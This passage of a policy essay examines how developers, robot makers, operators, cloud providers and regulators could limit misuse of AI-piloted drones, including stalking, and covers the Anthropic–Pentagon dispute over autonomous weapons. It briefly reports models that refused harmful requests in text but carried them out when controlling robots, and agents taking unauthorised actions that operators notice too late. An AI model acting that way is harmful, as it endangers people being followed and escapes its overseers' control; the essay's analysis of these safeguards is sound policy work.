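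Requests to follow people are even harder to filter. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a year about drone software, and 100 come from people who plan to stalk someone. A classifier that catches 90% of the stalkers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 lawful ones. If the developer blocked them all, more than 99% of the blocked requests would be lawful. A large company could easily have staff check every flag, which would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. But a stalker and a rescue volunteer may type exactly the same request, so the staff often couldn't tell them apart.

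Vetted access avoids part of this problem because the developer checks the customer rather than each request. A mountain rescue team could prove its identity once and then use the model with fewer restrictions. Small volunteer groups would find the paperwork hardest. Checking an organisation also reveals little about its individual members, so a police force would pass even if one of its officers wanted to use the model to find his former wife.

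Developers can do little about over-delegation. A property company that lets an agent inspect roofs and never looks at the footage has a lawful purpose, so no classifier would flag it. Developers are better placed than anyone else to act against unauthorised use, because they train the model, can monitor it, and can withhold it from release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Robot makers

A robot maker's limits apply whichever AI model gives the commands. The maker can require an account before the machine works, reject commands from outside programs, cap height and speed, and send out updates when it finds a fault. It could also require someone to press a button on a drone before each take-off. An AI agent cannot do this, so the button would prevent most unauthorised flights, although an agent could still divert a drone after an employee had launched it. Companies that keep drones in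 automatic docking stations would strongly object, because they bought the stations to avoid sending anyone to the site.

Many of the limits that makers set today are voluntary. In October 2022, six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. In January 2025, DJI, the largest maker of camera drones, stopped blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States and began showing pilots a warning instead, on the grounds that the operator is responsible for the flight.

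Rejecting outside commands would hinder misuse the most, but it would also hinder useful work the most. Burke's control station and the University of Pennsylvania's search robots both relied on outside programs for commands. A maker could block such commands by default and allow them for customers who identify themselves.

### Operators and insurers

A company that runs drones can prevent careless delegation more directly than anyone else, because it decides what the AI agent may do and who supervises it. Aviation law usually requires the company to name a responsible person. Anthropic expects companies to start treating supervisors as a cost, and argues that efficiency alone should not decide whether to keep them.

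Even a well-run company could come to drop its supervisors, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one roof inspection in 10,000 ends in an accident that costs $200,000, or $20 per flight on average. A supervisor who earns $40 an hour and oversees eight flights an hour costs $5 per flight. If the supervisor prevents half of the accidents, the company saves $10 per flight and has reason to keep the supervisor. If a better model then makes accidents ten times rarer, the supervisor saves only $1 per flight and still costs $5.

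The company's calculation leaves out the people its drones film or follow by mistake, because these mistakes rarely cost it anything. Suppose a drone follows the wrong person once in 1,000 flights, and a regulator fines the company $10,000 each time. A supervisor who prevents half of these cases saves the company another $5 per flight, which is enough to justify keeping the supervisor. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more for unsupervised flights, but their prices would reflect only the harms that people can claim for.

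Responsibility also has to fall on someone who can pay. Perlo and colleagues suggest copying the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, is legally liable while a car drives itself. They worry that relying strictly on product liability could discourage manufacturers from building useful machines. They also raise the option of banning robots from situations where nobody could appeal to a human.

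Duties on operators don't stop a man from using his own drone to follow someone. Operators can limit which machines an AI has access to in case it acts without permission, but the software incidents of 2026 suggest that many operators would notice unauthorized actions too late.

### Cloud and network providers

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways cloud companies might detect misuse: checking customers' identities, scanning some customers' activity, and looking for unusual patterns of computing. They find a combination most promising. For example, a suspicious request together with a sudden rise in computing might justify opening particular logs, unless the customer had a verified, legitimate reason. They warn that nobody has studied in depth whether this would be legal, affordable or technically possible, and that critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules.

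Monitoring data centres for unusual computing is a poor way to detect drone misuse. Claude Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes to connect to a robot dog and complete its first tasks, which would hardly stand out in a data centre. Monitoring is better suited to detecting work that takes enormous amounts of computing, such as searching many programs for security flaws.

A mobile network could disconnect a drone that relies on it to reach a remote AI model. This would not affect a drone controlled over its own radio link, or one running software that a model has already written. Disconnecting a drone also prevents its operator from stepping in, so the drone must be able to respond safely on its own. Computing providers are more useful against an agent that runs on their computers without permission, because they can shut those computers down.

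### Testing the model together with the machine

A government can require all of these companies to act, but existing law mostly governs where machines may go and who is responsible for them. Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to test and certify robots that use AI before the public encounters them. Each robot would come with a "model card" that describes its model's training data, its safety test results, and the places it is meant to work. Governments could then forbid its use anywhere else and enforce this through audits and remote identification.

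The requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the laboratories that now check materials and locks to evaluate AI. They suggest that either a national laboratory or private testers do it instead.

Goemans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the developer's side. They argue that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what people add after its release, including extra computing time, other software, restricted data and physical machines. They therefore want developers to work with hardware manufacturers to learn how people will use models with the hardware, and to adapt their tests. They also think a company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it should share responsibility for safety. Goemans and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which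 would benefit if responsibility moved to its customers, though they also want developers to keep testing their own models.

They discuss the objection that testing the model alone would catch the worst dangers, because the underlying model limits what any product can do. They answer that additions to a model let more people reach dangerous results, even if the best results still require the best model. The robot tests support their position for a different reason. Models that refused harmful requests in text often carried them out when they controlled a robot, which testing the models alone would have missed.

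Joint testing of models and robots could become very expensive. Twenty models and fifty kinds of robot make 1,000 combinations, and if each model changes four times a year, that means 4,000 tests a year. A regulator could reduce the number by testing only the combinations that companies sell and repeating the full test only after major changes. But this would miss combinations that customers make by connecting a model to a robot themselves, as Anthropic's researchers did when they programmed their robot dogs.

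Tests for use in a town would have to cover more than collisions. An examiner could put two people in similar coats in front of the camera, withdraw permission halfway through a flight, or ask the agent to follow a named woman.

### Open-weight models and home-built machines

A developer's bans and classifiers no longer constrain someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. If the model runs on that person's own computer, no cloud company can see what they are doing either. Anthropic warns against treating the best closed models' lead over open-weight models as a safeguard, because open-weight models will eventually catch up.

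Extra computing time can already narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working. The extra time would seriously handicap a model steering a drone, but it hardly matters to someone who leaves a model writing drone software overnight.

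A home-built drone also avoids the manufacturer's account and default limits. Controls on its parts are not very promising. According to GovAI, Nvidia's Jetsons are the most widely used chips for running AI on drones, but US adversaries in China and Russia use them too, and several competitors offer alternatives.

Some controls apply whichever AI model someone uses. Stalking is still a crime, and explosives and toxic chemicals are no easier to obtain. Police can act against an unregistered drone without proving why someone was flying it. A company that could lose its licence also has to supervise its fleet properly, whether its model is open or closed.

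Controls on ordinary products are still worth having, because many people will use whatever is easiest. To avoid the controls of both the AI developer and the drone manufacturer, a person has to set up their own model and build their own drone. AI makes both easier, but a jealous former partner may well give up at the first refusal, or fly the drone by hand. The person being followed needs help whether or not AI is flying the drone. A telephone line could let anyone report a drone's identification number and have the police contact its owner, which would work against any registered drone. Goemans and colleagues call measures that help people cope with harm "societal resilience", and recommend them because the other controls will sometimes fail.

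### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

All this assumes that the state is the one setting limits. In 2026, a developer tried to limit the state.

In July 2025, the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

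Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and says that even fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence, but he argues that today's models are not reliable enough and that the necessary oversight does not exist. He says the department did not accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

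According to Amodei, the department threatened to stop using Claude, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

The government carried out the designation. It also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and covered only the use of Claude directly in the department's contracts. He also denies wanting any role in operational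 decisions, since the two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use.

The government argues that an army cannot depend on a tool whose maker decides what it may do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) stresses that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

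The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected any mission. If both are right, they were arguing about who would decide on such uses in future. Allowing "any lawful use" would leave that decision mostly to the department, which can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons.

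Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August, the California court struck down one designation. It found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech and called the government's record of reasons "slim". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and covered by the contract.

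The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also says the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases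 since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November.

The appeals court did not order Anthropic to remove its safeguards, so a developer can still refuse. But the ruling makes refusal expensive, and one company's refusal is a weak limit on a government that can buy from its competitors. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI at about the same time as the designation. Some members of Congress want to set rules for the Pentagon that would apply whichever company it buys from.

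The majority's decision does not directly affect developers' rules for ordinary customers. But its reasoning relied on Anthropic building restrictions into Claude, which every developer does when it trains its model to refuse harmful requests.

### Should developers help to build military drones?

GovAI urges American developers to consider "trusted access programs", in which vetted defence firms could use the best coding models with fewer safeguards. Defence firms struggle to get closed models to write military software and cannot train them further on military data. Open-weight models solve both problems, but the best ones are Chinese. GovAI fears that the US military will have to choose between Chinese models, which might contain unacceptable vulnerabilities, and less reliable American ones.

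Rebecca Gordon, writing in The Intercept in August 2026, called for restraint on lethal AI drones. GovAI acknowledges valid concerns about speeding up autonomous weapons, but wants developers to weigh them against the risks of staying out. It also wants developers to watch how US adversaries use the developers' own coding agents for drone work.

The effect of developers refusing access depends on how defence firms would respond. If they would build the same drones with a Chinese model, refusing mainly makes the drones less reliable, which could endanger civilians as well as soldiers. If they would build fewer drones or build them later, refusing gives governments more time to agree on rules. GovAI's findings support the first possibility for simple systems, because GovAI expects militaries to field less robust ones anyway, especially where no civilians are present. The findings support it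 less strongly for the most advanced systems, which general-purpose models cannot yet run reliably.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. GovAI recommends that the military keep training large numbers of human pilots and test whether autonomous systems make decisions to human standards under harsh conditions. Steckler, who works at GovAI, warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could endanger soldiers and make war more likely. Amodei offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable.

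Vetted access would also create a risk outside the military. A vetted firm that built good software for finding and following people could sell a civilian version or have the software stolen. The AI developer's safeguards would not apply to the finished program.

### Should anyone publish drone tests?

One complaint about Drone-Bench is that publicly measuring how well models can follow people might encourage developers to compete on that ability. Andon Labs responds that people need to see the danger.

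Published results can also help safety teams notice when outsiders have found a way to make a released model more capable. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers keep watching public leaderboards after release.

How much a publication helps a stalker depends on what it contains. A ranking of models helps little, because the stalker would probably have picked one of the newest anyway. Working software that finds a person from a photograph would save them most of the effort. Explanations of why one model's software did better than another's would help more than a ranking but less than working software. Anthropic published some of these explanations in its report on simulated weapons.

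Testers could publish scores and failures but share their code only with people they have vetted. This would make it harder for outsiders to verify the results, which matters when the tester works with a company that sells the models. Andon Labs partly addressed this problem by not giving Anthropic access to Drone-Bench. An independent institute with access to the code could repeat the tests and confirm the scores without publicly releasing code that can fly a drone.
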